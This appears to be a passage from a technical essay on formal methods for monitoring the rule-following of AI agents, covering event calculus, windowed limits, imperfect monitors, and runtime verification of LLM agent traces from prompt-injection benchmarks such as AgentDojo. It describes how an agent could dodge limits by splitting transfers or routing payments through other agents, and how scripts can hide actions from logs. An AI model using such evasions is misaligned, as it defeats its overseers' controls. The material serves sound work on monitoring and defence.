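His general axiom uses a predicate Trajectory(q, t₁, p, t₂), which means that if a period of change q begins at t₁, then p holds at t₂. In the notation used here for the event calculus, it is:

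HoldsAt(p, t₂) ← Happens(e, t₁) ∧ Initiates(e, q, t₁) ∧ t₁ < t₂ ∧ ¬Clipped(t₁, q, t₂) ∧ Trajectory(q, t₁, p, t₂)

Clipped(t₁, q, t₂) means that some event ends q between the two times. For R5, let spending(r) be a period in which the servers cost r dollars an hour:

Trajectory(spending(r), t₁, total(y), t₂) ← HoldsAt(total(x), t₁) ∧ y = x + r · (t₂ − t₁)

Launching server B ends a period of spending at 20 dollars an hour and begins one at 40. Shanahan gives the same treatment to two taps that fill one tank. He advises against describing the whole process as one period with a varying rate, because that confuses discrete change with continuous change.

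The event calculus normally assumes that a fluent keeps its value until an event changes it. On that assumption, the total at 01:00 would be both 0 and 20. In *The Event Calculus Explained*, Shanahan uses a predicate called Releases to exempt a fluent from the assumption after a given event. Here, launching a server would release the total.

When the water in the sink reaches the overflow, it stops rising. Shanahan calls this "autotermination". One of his axioms makes the threshold event happen, and another makes that event end the period of change. Copying both axioms for R5 would be a mistake, because the theory would then imply that spending stops at 100 dollars and that the agent never breaks the rule. That would be correct only if the cloud provider cut off the servers at the limit. Otherwise, the rule-writer should keep the first axiom and leave out the second.

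Shanahan also warns that his axioms fail if two taps are turned on or off simultaneously, and this affects the stops at 05:00. Each stop subtracts 20 from the old rate of 40, which gives a new rate of 20 instead of the correct 0. The situation calculus avoids this problem if it puts the two stops in sequence, as in the table above.

Miller (1995) also adds triggered events of this kind to the situation calculus in *A Case Study in Reasoning about Actions and Continuous Change*, but has to combine several types of default reasoning to do so.

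### Asking for the total at any time

In Reiter's version, a quantity has a value only at the time of an action. To find the total at 03:45, a programmer has to add an action at 03:45 that does nothing except mark the time. *Hybrid Temporal Situation Calculus* (Batusov, De Giacomo and Soutchanski, 2018) removes this need by giving each continuous quantity its own time argument. Ordinary fluents provide the "context" that determines how the quantity changes.

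Let cost(t, s) be the total at time t in situation s, and cost₀(s) the total when s begins. R5 needs two axioms:

- cost(t, s) = y ↔ (rate(s) > 0 ∧ y = cost₀(s) + rate(s) · (t − start(s))) ∨ (rate(s) = 0 ∧ y = cost₀(s))
- cost₀(do(a, s)) = y ↔ (a is the midnight reset ∧ y = 0) ∨ (a is not the midnight reset ∧ y = cost(time(a), s))

The first, a "state evolution axiom", covers change within a situation and keeps the quantity constant if no context for change applies. The second covers what happens at an action, including sudden jumps. R5 needs such a jump because its limit applies to each day separately.

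Regression still works in this calculus. To find the total at 03:45:

1. cost(03:45, s₂) = cost₀(s₂) + 40 · 1.75, because an hour and three quarters have passed since 02:00.
2. cost₀(s₂) = cost(02:00, s₁) = cost₀(s₁) + 20 · 2.
3. cost₀(s₁) = cost(00:00, S0) = 0.
4. Hence the total is 0 + 40 + 70 = 110 dollars, and R5 is broken.

Batusov and colleagues work through a similar calculation for 100 cars at a traffic light. They also use a natural action for the moment when a queue becomes empty, but its only precondition is that the queue's length is zero. Under Reiter's definition of an executable history, the action would therefore have to occur repeatedly at the same instant. Their example needs a condition like cost(s) < 100 to prevent this.

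An auditor who checks a whole history also needs to know when each situation ended. The formula for s₂ gives a total of 200 dollars at 06:00, as if nobody had stopped the servers. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, solve this by defining end(s, σ), the time of the next action after s in the history σ. R5 can then use the following test:

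Over(σ) ↔ ∃s ∃t (s ⊑ σ ∧ start(s) ≤ t ∧ t ≤ end(s, σ) ∧ cost(t, s) > 100)

A program that has to raise the alarm during the night cannot wait for the next action. After each launch or stop, it can calculate when the total will reach 100 dollars and set a timer for that time.

### Which action broke the limit?

Khan and colleagues also ask which action caused a quantity to cross a threshold. Their method finds the situation in which the quantity crossed the threshold, and then the action that switched on the context in force in that situation.

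In their example, a pipe in a nuclear power plant ruptures at second 5, the cooling system fails at second 15, somebody measures the radiation at second 20, and somebody repairs the pipe at second 26. The core starts at −50 degrees. After the rupture it heats by 35 degrees per second, and after the cooling failure by 100 degrees per second, so it reaches 1,000 degrees at second 22. The last action before that was the measurement, but it had no effect on the temperature, and the method correctly identifies the cooling failure as the primary cause.

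For R5, which launch the method picks depends on how the rule-writer divides the contexts. The axiom for cost(t, s) has only one context in which the total changes, rate(s) > 0. The launch of server A made that condition true at 00:00, so the method picks that launch. If each rate had its own context, as each combination of faults does in the power plant, the method would pick the launch of server B at 02:00.

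The second answer seems more useful. Without the launch of server B, server A would have cost exactly 100 dollars by 05:00, which R5 allows. But if both servers had run until 06:00, server A alone would have cost 120 dollars, breaking the limit even without the second launch. Khan and colleagues therefore test whether an action was a cause by removing it together with any other action that would have had the same effect later.

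A launch can cause a breach of R5 without itself being a violation. After launching server B, the agent could still have complied by stopping both servers at 03:30. It broke the rule by leaving them running, so a breach of R5 is a kind of omission, with a deadline that the agent's own actions can change.

### A correct model or a frequent reading

All these methods predict the total from a formula, so they are only as accurate as the formula. If server B really costs 30 dollars an hour, the total reaches 100 dollars at 03:12. An alarm set for 03:30 comes 18 minutes late, when the total is 115 dollars. Batusov and colleagues state that the axioms must list every reason why the quantity can change. If the rule-writer forgets a storage fee, every derivation will leave it out.

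A mistake about the form of the change can be worse. Suppose the provider charges for each hour in advance. The total is 80 dollars after the charges at 02:00 and jumps to 120 at 03:00. The total never equals 100, so the natural action limit(t) never occurs. In this case, however, the charges themselves are events, and the ordinary checker finds the breach at 03:00.

Reiter's program calculates a schedule for a robot that delivers coffee, but he treats the schedule as an idealisation because the robot's wheels may slip and its travel times vary. He suggests that the robot read its clock after each action and recalculate the rest of the schedule.

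A company can do something similar by reading the bill every five minutes. This requires up-to-date figures from the provider and an upper limit on the rate, but not an exact formula. At 40 dollars an hour or less, the total rises by at most 3.34 dollars between readings. If the program stops the servers as soon as a reading shows 96 dollars or more, the total cannot pass 100 dollars before they stop.

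### Eleven small transfers

An agent can also avoid breaking a rule by dividing its conduct into small acts. Suppose a company lets its agent pay invoices but forbids any single transfer above 10,000 dollars. Eleven transfers of 1,000 dollars all comply, although they add up to 11,000. If the company wants to limit the total, the rule forbids the wrong event type.

The repair is to add up the transfers within a period, or "window". Let sent(w, t, s) be the sum of all transfers in the history s that took place in the period of length w ending at t:

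- sent(w, t, S0) = 0
- sent(w, t, do(transfer(x, u), s)) = sent(w, t, s) + x if t − w < u ≤ t, and sent(w, t, s) otherwise
- Other actions leave sent unchanged.
- Permitted(transfer(x, t), s) ↔ sent(24 hours, t, s) + x ≤ 10,000

After ten transfers of 1,000 dollars in one day, the rule forbids an eleventh because it would bring the total to 11,000. The rule also forbids a single transfer of 11,000 dollars, which makes the original rule unnecessary. Unlike the server bill, this total changes only when the agent acts, so a monitor can enforce the rule by refusing the eleventh transfer.

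The choice of window determines what the rule catches:

- A total that returns to zero at midnight needs only one stored number, but the agent can send 10,000 dollars at 23:59 and another 10,000 at 00:01.
- A moving window of 24 hours prevents this, but the program has to store the time and amount of each recent transfer. An agent that sends 1,000 dollars every two and a half hours still complies, although its first eleven transfers take only 25 hours.
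- A window of a week catches those transfers, but with the same limit it also blocks an agent that pays a routine invoice of 2,000 dollars every day.
- A total that never expires catches everything eventually, and in the end blocks every payment.

A company can combine time windows, for example by limiting transfers to 10,000 dollars a day and 30,000 a month. It also has to decide which transfers to add up. An agent can get around a limit per recipient by dividing the money between recipients, and a limit per agent by passing some of the payments to another agent.

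### Judging the quantity directly

Engineers often leave actions out and judge the recorded quantity itself. Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, applies to signals, which are quantities that vary over time. Its basic formulas compare a signal with a number, and its operators "always" and "eventually" carry time limits. R5 becomes:

always[0 h, 24 h] (cost ≤ 100)

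The logic can also measure how far a rule is satisfied or broken, which is known as robustness. The margin of "cost ≤ 100" at a given time is 100 minus the cost. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. In the example, the smallest margin is 100 − 160 = −60, so the agent broke the rule by 60 dollars. If it had stopped both servers at 03:00, the margin would have been +20.

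A margin shows a planner how close it is to a breach, unlike a yes-or-no answer. But it doesn't reflect how long the breach lasted, so being 60 dollars over for a minute scores the same as being over by that amount all day. Standard signal temporal logic also has no operator for sums, so somebody has to calculate the 24-hour total of transfers first and supply it as a signal. It has no quantifiers over objects, so R2 would need separate signals for each customer record. It also has no symbol for permission and no way to express whose duty it is to keep the cost down.

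### Do deontic frameworks lack a bridge to continuous control?

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, argue that deontic logic produces only verdicts such as "permitted" and "forbidden", and that to their knowledge no existing deontic framework connects such norms with continuous control. They propose to replace each norm i with a function φᵢ that is zero or positive when the agent complies and negative when it does not. The weighted sum of the violations is Ψ = Σ αᵢ · max(0, −φᵢ), where αᵢ is the importance of norm i. A filter then replaces the agent's proposed action u₀ with the action u that minimises:

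‖u − u₀‖² + η · Ψ(u)

The first term keeps the correction small, and η sets how much a violation counts.

The claim is right about the logics of permission discussed so far, which do not specify how far a controller should turn a dial. It is less convincing about what the language can express, because once the hybrid situation calculus defines cost(t, s), a rule-writer can define a margin as 100 − cost(t, s) in the same first-order language and base a prohibition on it. Tummala and Inclezan's penalties also grade violations within a deontic policy language, although only in steps. These frameworks lack a method for choosing the corrected action.

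The filter can fail to enforce a prohibition. Suppose the agent proposes a transfer of 12,000 dollars and the limit is 10,000. The filter chooses the amount u, in thousands of dollars, that minimises (u − 12)² + η · max(0, u − 10). With η = 2 the minimum is at u = 11, so the filter approves a transfer of 11,000 dollars, which is still forbidden. It reduces the transfer to 10,000 dollars only if η is at least 4.

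Batzorig and colleagues want to judge whole courses of conduct, because small deviations can add up to an unacceptable result. But adding up Ψ does not detect the eleven transfers. If φ is 10,000 minus the size of the transfer, each 1,000-dollar transfer has φ = 9,000 and Ψ = 0, so the sum is also 0. To detect them, φ has to refer to the total in a window, so somebody still has to define that total and choose the window.

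The method also assumes that actions have sizes and that the filter can choose a slightly different action. This is true of payments, speeds and temperatures. The assumption makes little sense for R2, because the agent either deletes record 4471 or does not.

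## What can be judged when only part of the behaviour is seen?

The rules so far assume a complete history and an agent that knows the relevant facts. In practice, either assumption can fail. The log may show only that the agent ran a script. A monitor then cannot determine from the log whether the script uploaded a confidential file, which makes it hard to establish whether a breach occurred. Or the log may show the upload, but the agent did not know that the file was confidential, which raises the question of what the agent ought to have done.

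### Histories that fit the trace

A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. A history is compatible with a trace if it would have produced that trace. This gives three possible verdicts on a rule:

- A breach is *certain* if every compatible history contains one.
- A breach is *possible* if at least one compatible history contains one.
- A breach is *ruled out* if no compatible history contains one.

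Suppose the trace shows that the agent opened the salary file at 14:02, and that at 14:05 it "ran script". Nobody kept a copy of the script. Let s₁ be do(open(salaries), S0), and suppose that only two histories fit:

- σ₁ = do(total(salaries), s₁): the script added up the salaries.
- σ₂ = do(send(salaries, rossi), do(total(salaries), s₁)): the script added up the salaries and then uploaded the file to Rossi, who is outside the company.

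The log records a script as a single call, so both histories produce the same trace. Only σ₂ breaks R4 under the definition of Leak, so a breach is possible but not certain.

Further evidence can rule out histories. If the script ran on a machine without a network connection, σ₂ is ruled out, and so is the breach. If a network log shows that the machine sent the whole file to Rossi's server, σ₁ is ruled out and the breach is certain.

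An observer can also be certain that a breach occurred without knowing exactly which action the agent took. If only two histories are compatible with the observations, and the script sent the file to Rossi in one and to another outsider in the other, the agent has leaked the file either way.

"Certain" here means certain given the theory of actions. If the rule-writer forgot that a manager can publish the salary file without leaving an entry in the log, the checker may report a breach as certain when none happened.

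How a company should treat a possible breach depends on the decision it has to make. Penalising an agent, or the team that runs it, for every possible breach would be unfair. But if the company waits for certainty before it restricts scripts, it may lose the file. A trace that is too weak to justify a penalty can therefore still be enough to refuse the next script.

### Changing the rule to fit the monitor

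Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, define a monitor by the yes-or-no tests it can run on each state. The monitor cannot distinguish two histories if these tests give the same results at every step. It reports a violation if all the histories it cannot distinguish from the actual one violate the rule, and compliance if none does. Otherwise it returns "undefined".

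In one example, cars drive at 60, 70 or 80 miles per hour on a road with a limit of 60, and a camera can only tell whether a car is going faster than 70. The camera reports a violation for a car at 80, but its answer is undefined for a car at 60 or 70.

One remedy is to add monitors. Alechina and colleagues report that Bulling and colleagues studied in 2013 how to combine several monitors into an ideal one. For R4, a company could combine the log of tool calls with a network log. Extra monitors can be expensive, and sometimes nobody can observe the missing events.

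Alechina and colleagues instead weaken the rule until the monitor can always answer. A prohibition has a condition that activates it, a forbidden state and a deadline that ends it. They replace each part with a formula built from the monitor's questions:

- The new condition and the new forbidden state cover only cases that the old ones certainly covered.
- The new deadline covers every case that the old one might have covered, so the prohibition never lasts too long.

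In the road example, the forbidden state narrows from "70 or 80" to "80". For an obligation, the required state becomes broader, so a duty to drive at 60 should become a duty to drive at 60 or 70. The paper's example mistakenly gives "faster than 70" here, which contradicts the paper's definition.

Anyone who breaks the weakened rule has also broken the original one, so nobody is flagged unfairly. Alechina and colleagues also prove that any other rule with this property misses at least as many violations. Finding the best approximation can take exponential time.

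Suppose the office monitor can see the recipient of a message and whether a file is labelled "confidential", but not the file's contents. If every labelled file is confidential, R4 weakens to "the agent must not send labelled files outside the company". The monitor then misses confidential files without a label and anything a script uploads without a visible message.

A company that wants to block leaks before they happen may prefer to strengthen the rule to forbid everything that *might* be a leak, including any script with network access. This version misses no leaks but also stops harmless work. A weakened rule is more suitable for deciding penalties.

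### Reconstructing actions that nobody saw

In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, Criado and Such (2015) keep the rule and the monitor unchanged and try to infer the actions that the monitor did not observe. In their example, three robots move between six offices, and no robot may enter an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only some of the corridors.

At the start, robot 1 is in office a, robot 2 in d and robot 3 in e. All three then move, but the cameras see only robot 1, going from a to b. In the next step, a camera sees robot 3 going from a to b. The monitor can now reason backwards:

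1. Robot 3 was in e and is next seen leaving a, so it must have moved from e to a.
2. Robot 1 was in a when that move began, so robot 3 broke the rule.
3. The corridors from d lead only to a and e, so robot 2 moved to one of them.
4. Robots occupied both offices, so robot 2 also broke the rule.

Criado and Such call robot 3's violation "identified", because the monitor can determine which action it was. Robot 2's violation is only "discovered", because the monitor can determine that it happened but not which move it was. Both are certain breaches in the sense defined above.

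An exhaustive method finds every combination of unseen actions that fits the evidence and keeps only the actions that appear in all of them. It misses robot 2's violation because neither of that robot's possible moves appears in every combination. A faster, approximate method lists each robot's possible actions separately and also reports a violation if all of a robot's options are forbidden.

If several forbidden actions remain possible, Criado and Such suggest that a system with a presumption of innocence should assume the least serious one. For R4, a monitor that detects that the agent exported a confidential file, but not in what form, would assume that the agent encrypted it. The agent certainly breached R4a, but only possibly R4b.

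They tested the approximate method in simulations with up to 500 offices and 250 robots, each of which moved at random. The table shows what share of violations each monitor detected:

| Corridors with cameras | Seen actions only | Reconstruction: identified | Reconstruction: discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

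Reconstruction helps more when the robots have fewer options. When there were only as many corridors as offices, it identified 98 percent of violations, against 51 percent for a monitor that used only the actions it saw. When corridors connected every pair of offices, reconstruction identified 49 percent and discovered another 7 percent, against 42 percent for the monitor. An agent that can run scripts is more like a robot in the fully connected building, since "ran script" could describe almost anything the machine can do.

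The basic version of the method also assumes that the monitor has complete information about the initial state, that only the agents' actions change the state, and that every action has a predictable effect. These assumptions may not hold in an office.

### Why missing entries affect some rules more than others

Criado and Such treat prohibitions and obligations differently when a monitor sees only some of the agents' actions. Seeing one forbidden action is enough to establish that an agent has violated a prohibition, but the monitor has to know everything the agents did to establish compliance. For an obligation, seeing the required action once establishes compliance, but the monitor needs a complete record to establish a violation.

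R3 is an obligation, so an incomplete log is never enough to prove a breach. If the log shows an installation but no notice, the agent may have sent the notice through a channel the log does not cover. A company that wants to enforce R3 should therefore specify a channel for notices and record everything sent through it.

R2 prohibits only *unapproved* deletions, so even if the log shows the deletion, a breach also depends on the absence of an approval. If managers sometimes approve deletions by telephone, a log of tool calls cannot establish that a deletion was unapproved. The event calculus would report a breach anyway, whereas a checker that considers every history compatible with the log would report only a possible breach.

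### Five rules on recorded attacks

Incomplete records also limit tests on agents built on language models. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applies formal rules to traces that other researchers published. The study did not run any agents, so its results show which traces the rules flag, not what would happen if a program blocked the flagged calls.

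They wrote the rules in metric first-order temporal logic. This extends first-order logic with operators for time, such as "once" (at some time up to now), "previously" (at the last entry in the log) and "since". "Metric" means that these operators can carry time limits. In this logic, R2 requires the following to hold at every entry in the log:

∀r (delete(r) → previously((¬revoke(r) ∧ ¬delete(r)) since approve(r)))

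The formula requires that an approval to delete r still be in force when the agent deletes r. Like the version of R2 in Gabaldon's extension of the situation calculus, it refers directly to the past instead of using a fluent.

MonPoly, a program that Basin and colleagues presented in 2011, reads a log and reports each entry at which such a formula is false. One of the timed rules that Kekatos and colleagues wrote for MonPoly allows an export only if somebody consented to it within the last 24 hours. If somebody consented at hour 0, MonPoly accepts an export at hour 12 and reports one at hour 48.

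The main study used five general rules. Each requires an earlier approval for one class of action:

- destroying something, such as deleting a file or cancelling a booking
- switching off a protection
- committing money
- sending or sharing data
- operating or configuring a device

The rule for the first class is ∀a (destructive(a) → once approved(a)), and the others have the same form. A script assigned tools to classes by looking for keywords in their names, such as "delete" or "transfer".

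The traces came from three benchmarks. AgentDojo tests whether instructions planted in e-mails and other data can take over an agent. STAC contains chains of tool calls that look harmless one by one but end in a harmful step. R-Judge contains records that its makers labelled safe or unsafe. The AgentDojo figures below are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

| Traces | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
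| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, benign runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 71 of 301 | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, safe records | 44 of 270 | 16.3% |

In 1,012 of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 342, a rule fired only at that call. But the rules also flagged more than a quarter of the benign runs, and Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the rules are suitable for selecting traces for human review but not for blocking calls automatically.

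The rules flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks and 79.2 percent of benign runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks, but 16.5 percent of successful attacks and 11.1 percent of benign runs on its travel tasks. The results on R-Judge are weak because many of its unsafe records involve harmful content, such as bad advice, which a rule about types of action cannot detect.

Three other monitors flagged the same number of STAC chains as MonPoly, and one of them, VeriMon, has a machine-checked proof of correctness. This is good evidence that the programs evaluate the formula correctly, but all four used the same classification of tools, so their agreement is no evidence that the classification is right.

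One classification error came from the keyword "ack", which was meant for acknowledgements but also matched the end of "slack". The monitor treated inviting a user to Slack, a messaging service, as an approval, so it stopped flagging later actions in the same run. Kekatos and colleagues corrected this and a similar error after seeing the first results. Detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6 to 70.1 percent, and the share of benign runs flagged fell from 31.7 to 29.3 percent.

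### Why the rules only found risky types of action

The five rules mention the past, but on AgentDojo the past made no difference:

1. The first rule fires when destructive(a) is true and "once approved(a)" is false.
2. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so "once approved(a)" is always false.
3. Hence the rule fires exactly when destructive(a) is true.

A list of forbidden keywords would have given the same verdicts. The other two benchmarks are only slightly better, with explicit approvals in 6 of the 483 STAC chains and 2 of the 571 R-Judge records. None of the three has real timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues had to test rules with time limits on logs they had written themselves.

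AgentDojo has no approvals because each run contains only one user message, which sets the task. This is partly why the rule flags so many benign runs. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the agent pays it, the rule flags the payment because no separate approval followed the request. A company might reasonably count the original request as approval, and the monitor would then have to decide whether the request covered that particular payment.

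STAC conversations have 2.61 user messages on average, so approvals can occur. Kekatos and colleagues searched the text of these messages instead of the names of tools and found language granting permission in 39 chains, but it came before the harmful step in only 3 of them.

For comparison, 1,980 traces from τ-bench average 7.08 user messages. τ-bench tests agents on airline and retail tasks and requires them to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. In 1,039 of the traces (52.5 percent), the user explicitly gave permission before the agent made the change. Approvals are therefore not inherently hard to record. However, τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it cannot be used to measure how many attacks the five rules would catch when approvals are available.

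Even when a trace contains an apparent approval, the rule may be wrong to accept it. In STAC chain 395, the agent calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes something. The monitor treats the call as an approval and does not fire, although the trace contains no sign that a person approved anything. The version of the rule used on STAC also accepts any approval in the same chain, whatever it was for. R2 prevents this by using the same variable r for the approval and the deletion, but it excludes calls like "confirm_for_deletion" only if the company also specifies who may approve.

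### Checking who receives the money

Kekatos and colleagues then tried a narrower rule for AgentDojo's banking tasks. Instead of requiring an approval for every transfer, it flags a transfer only if the payee has not appeared earlier in the trace as a sender or recipient in the account data:

∀p (transfer(p) → once known_payee(p))

In one example, an agent makes the same three calls in two runs. It reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the first run it pays a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions. In the second it pays an account number that appears only in an e-mail from the attacker. A rule based only on the type of the last call has to treat both runs alike, while the new rule flags only the second.

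On the banking tasks, the share of benign runs flagged fell from 44 to 24 percent, and the share of successful attacks flagged fell from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. A similar rule for e-mail recipients reduced the share of benign runs flagged from 15.2 to 10.9 percent and the share of successful attacks flagged from 42.5 to 39.2 percent.

These figures are imprecise because there are only 25 benign banking runs and 46 benign e-mail runs for GPT-4o. Kekatos and colleagues therefore also combined the runs of all the models in AgentDojo. The new rule removed a false alarm in 75 of 700 benign banking runs, a difference they report as highly significant. But it could not have added a false alarm, because it can only fire where the old rule did. The new rule should be judged by how many false alarms it removes compared with how many attacks it misses.

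The new rule is better because its event type, "transfer to an unknown payee", is narrower and closer to what makes a transfer suspicious. It still flags honest payments to new suppliers, and it cannot detect a fraudulent payment to an existing one. It also relies on the earlier part of the trace, which is weak evidence if others can write to it.

### What the log should contain

Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event in a trace: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, state before, state after, and trust domain (how far the monitor can trust the origin of the data). They argue that these fields are easy to record because the software that runs the agent has the information when it calls a tool.

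The office rules show what the fields are for:

- R2 needs the object and the approval identifier, to match a deletion with the approval for that record.
- R3 needs the timestamp and the actor, because the notice must come from the agent within 60 minutes.
- R4 needs the object and the recipient, and the state before the action has to include the file's confidentiality.
- R5 needs the timestamp and the states, provided that they include the running cost.

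The fields are useful only if they can be filled. Kekatos and colleagues point out that the approval field will stay empty if the agent works without a person who can approve anything.

A complete set of fields would still not be enough if the log has one entry per tool call, because the entry for "ran script" may have no recipient even if the script sent the file to Rossi. The company would need separate entries for the files the script opened and the network connections it made. Alternatively, it can run scripts on a machine without network access, which prevents the upload, so the log doesn't need to record it.

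### What an agent ought to do when it lacks a fact

The other problem, which remains even with a perfect log, is that the agent may not have known all the relevant facts. Suppose everyone can see that the agent sent draft7 to a supplier and that draft7 was confidential, but the agent had no way of knowing it was confidential. R4 forbids sending it, but doing so may have been reasonable given what the agent knew.

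*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) presents Deontic Action Model Logic, a logic for duties under uncertainty. It represents what an agent knows by the set of possible worlds the agent cannot rule out, and it gives each world a number for how desirable it is. The expected value of an action is the average of these numbers over the worlds the agent considers possible after the action. The agent ought to perform the action with the highest expected value.

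The main example is the miners' puzzle, which Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane discussed in 2010. Ten miners are trapped together, either in shaft A or in shaft B, and water is about to flood both shafts. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the right one, all ten miners survive, and if they block the wrong one, all ten die. If they block neither, the water spreads between the shafts and one miner dies. With the number of survivors as the value, the averages are:

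- Block A: (10 + 0) / 2 = 5
- Block B: (0 + 10) / 2 = 5
- Block neither: (9 + 9) / 2 = 9

The rescuers ought to block neither shaft. Yet a simple argument seems to show otherwise:

1. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A.
2. If the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B.
3. The miners are in A or in B.
4. Hence either the rescuers ought to block A, or they ought to block B.

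Lines 1 and 2 are plausible if "ought" means what is best given the facts. In the conclusion that the rescuers should block neither, "ought" means what is best given their information. Here, the rescuers know that the best choice given their information is not the best choice given the facts.

The office agent can face the same choice with draft7. It can send the file, withhold it, or ask a manager first. Suppose sending is worth 10 if the file is public and 0 if it is confidential, withholding is worth 0 if it is public and 10 if it is confidential, and asking is worth 9 in both cases because it causes a short delay. If the agent does not know which case holds, the averages are 5 for sending, 5 for withholding and 9 for asking, so it ought to ask. An observer who knows the file is public would say the agent should have sent it without asking.

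New information can change a duty without changing any other fact. In another of Cignarale's examples, Alice has to choose a drug for a patient. One drug almost always works, but has no effect on patients with a certain allergy. The other works in 40 percent of cases, with or without the allergy. Alice does not know whether the patient is allergic, so the drugs' average values are 50 and 40, and she ought to give the first. Her colleague Bethany knows the patient is allergic. Once Bethany tells her, the values become 0 and 40, and Alice ought to give the second. The logic can express that Bethany ought to inform Alice because of what Alice ought to do once she knows. Similarly, a lawyer who has locked draft7 may have a duty to tell the agent.

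### Limits of the logic

Cignarale treats all the worlds that an agent considers possible as equally likely and leaves probabilities to future work. The results therefore depend on how the modeller divides up the possibilities. If the model has one world in which draft7 is confidential and ten separate worlds for ten kinds of public document, the average for sending rises to 100/11, or about 9.1, and sending becomes better than asking even though the agent has learned nothing.

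In this logic, O(α | φ) means "the agent ought to do α under the assumption that φ". It is defined as true if φ holds after α and α has the highest expected value. Assuming φ does not change which worlds the expected value is averaged over. "The rescuers ought to block A, assuming that the miners are in A" is therefore false until the rescuers learn where the miners are, so the logic rejects line 1 of the argument above without explaining why it seems true.

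There is also a mistake in the axioms. One of them states that O(α | φ ∧ ψ) is equivalent to O(α | φ) ∧ O(α | ψ). Another states that O(α | ¬φ) holds exactly when the precondition of α is true and O(α | φ) is false. Together they prove too much:

1. O(α | p ∧ ¬p) requires both O(α | p) and O(α | ¬p), by the first axiom.
2. By the second axiom, O(α | ¬p) requires O(α | p) to be false. Hence O(α | p ∧ ¬p) is false.
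3. By the second axiom again, O(α | ¬(p ∧ ¬p)) is true whenever the precondition of α is true.

The assumption in line 3 is a logical truth, so every action whose precondition is true becomes obligatory, including blocking shaft A. This contradicts the result the logic gives for the miners. The second axiom should also require α to have the highest expected value, so that the axiom agrees with the definition again.

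The logic has no operators for permission or prohibition yet, so it cannot express R4 directly. It would also treat a leak as one bad outcome to weigh against others. If finishing the task were valuable enough, the agent could have a duty to send a file that might be confidential.

### Should R4 depend on what the agent knew?

A company can write R4 so that the facts alone determine whether the agent has broken it. A monitor then needs evidence of what the agent sent, to whom, and whether it was confidential. However, an agent can then break the rule through no fault of its own, as it might with draft7.

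The company could instead forbid the agent to send a file that it *knows* to be confidential. This is fairer but harder to monitor, because the histories compatible with the trace now differ in what the agent knew as well as in what it did. A trace may show that the agent opened a file with a confidentiality notice on page 30, but not whether it took the notice into account. The rule also gives the agent a reason not to check files, since it breaks the rule only if it knows that the file it sends is confidential.

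It is better to keep the factual prohibition and add a rule that the agent must look up a file's confidentiality status before sending it outside the company, and must ask if the status is unclear. "Sending a file without having looked up its status" is an event type that depends only on recorded actions, so a monitor can detect it without information about the agent's beliefs and can block the call before the file leaves. If the agent looks up a confidential file, finds it wrongly listed as public, and sends it, the log will show a breach of R4 but no failure to check, which suggests that the company should correct the database rather than the agent.

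## How much of a real rule book can be written this way?

The office agent's five rules are short, and their author could adapt them to a checking program. Legislators and software developers seldom write with such a program in mind, so translating their rules into event types, conditions and deontic operators means deciding many things the original text leaves open.

### Five clauses

The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits marketing, putting into service or using a system that deploys subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. This applies if the objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Under Article 20(1), a provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that its high-risk system does not conform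 to the Act must immediately take the necessary corrective actions to bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate".

The third clause comes from τ-bench, whose agents must get the customer's confirmation before they change a booking. The last two come from instruction files that developers write for coding agents. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) quotes "Run the full test suite before committing" and "Data read from .env must not reach the network". Committing saves changes to a project's version history, and a .env file typically contains passwords and keys.

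| Clause | Event type | Condition | Operator | What is lost or left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | marketing, putting into service or using a system | it manipulates people, with the stated aim or effect and likely harm | forbidden | how to establish the aim and the likelihood; "materially", "significant" |
| Article 20(1) | correcting, withdrawing, disabling or recalling a system | the provider considers it non-compliant, or has reason to | obligatory | "immediately", "necessary", "as appropriate" |
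| Confirmation | changing a booking | the customer has confirmed the change | permitted only then | which messages count as confirmation |
| Test suite | committing | the tests have run | permitted only then | whether the tests must pass, and whether later edits matter |
| .env | sending data over the network | the data come from .env | forbidden | when data "come from" a file |

The confirmation rule has the same form as R2:

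Permitted(change(b, d), s) ↔ Confirmed(b, d, s)

Here b is the booking and d is the details of the change, such as the new flight and its price. Without d, a customer who agreed to a 50-dollar change would also count as having confirmed one that costs 500. The formula is simple, but someone still has to decide whether a reply like "Sounds good, but can I keep my seat?" makes Confirmed true.

The rule about tests needs a fluent:

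- Tested(do(a, s)) ↔ a = test ∨ (Tested(s) ∧ ¬∃f a = edit(f))
- Permitted(commit, s) ↔ Tested(s)

The translator added two sensible requirements that are not in the English sentence. The first formula requires a new test run after every edit, but an agent that runs the tests, rewrites a file and then commits has obeyed the sentence literally. In Zheng and colleagues' formal example, the test command must also finish successfully, although the sentence only requires running the tests.

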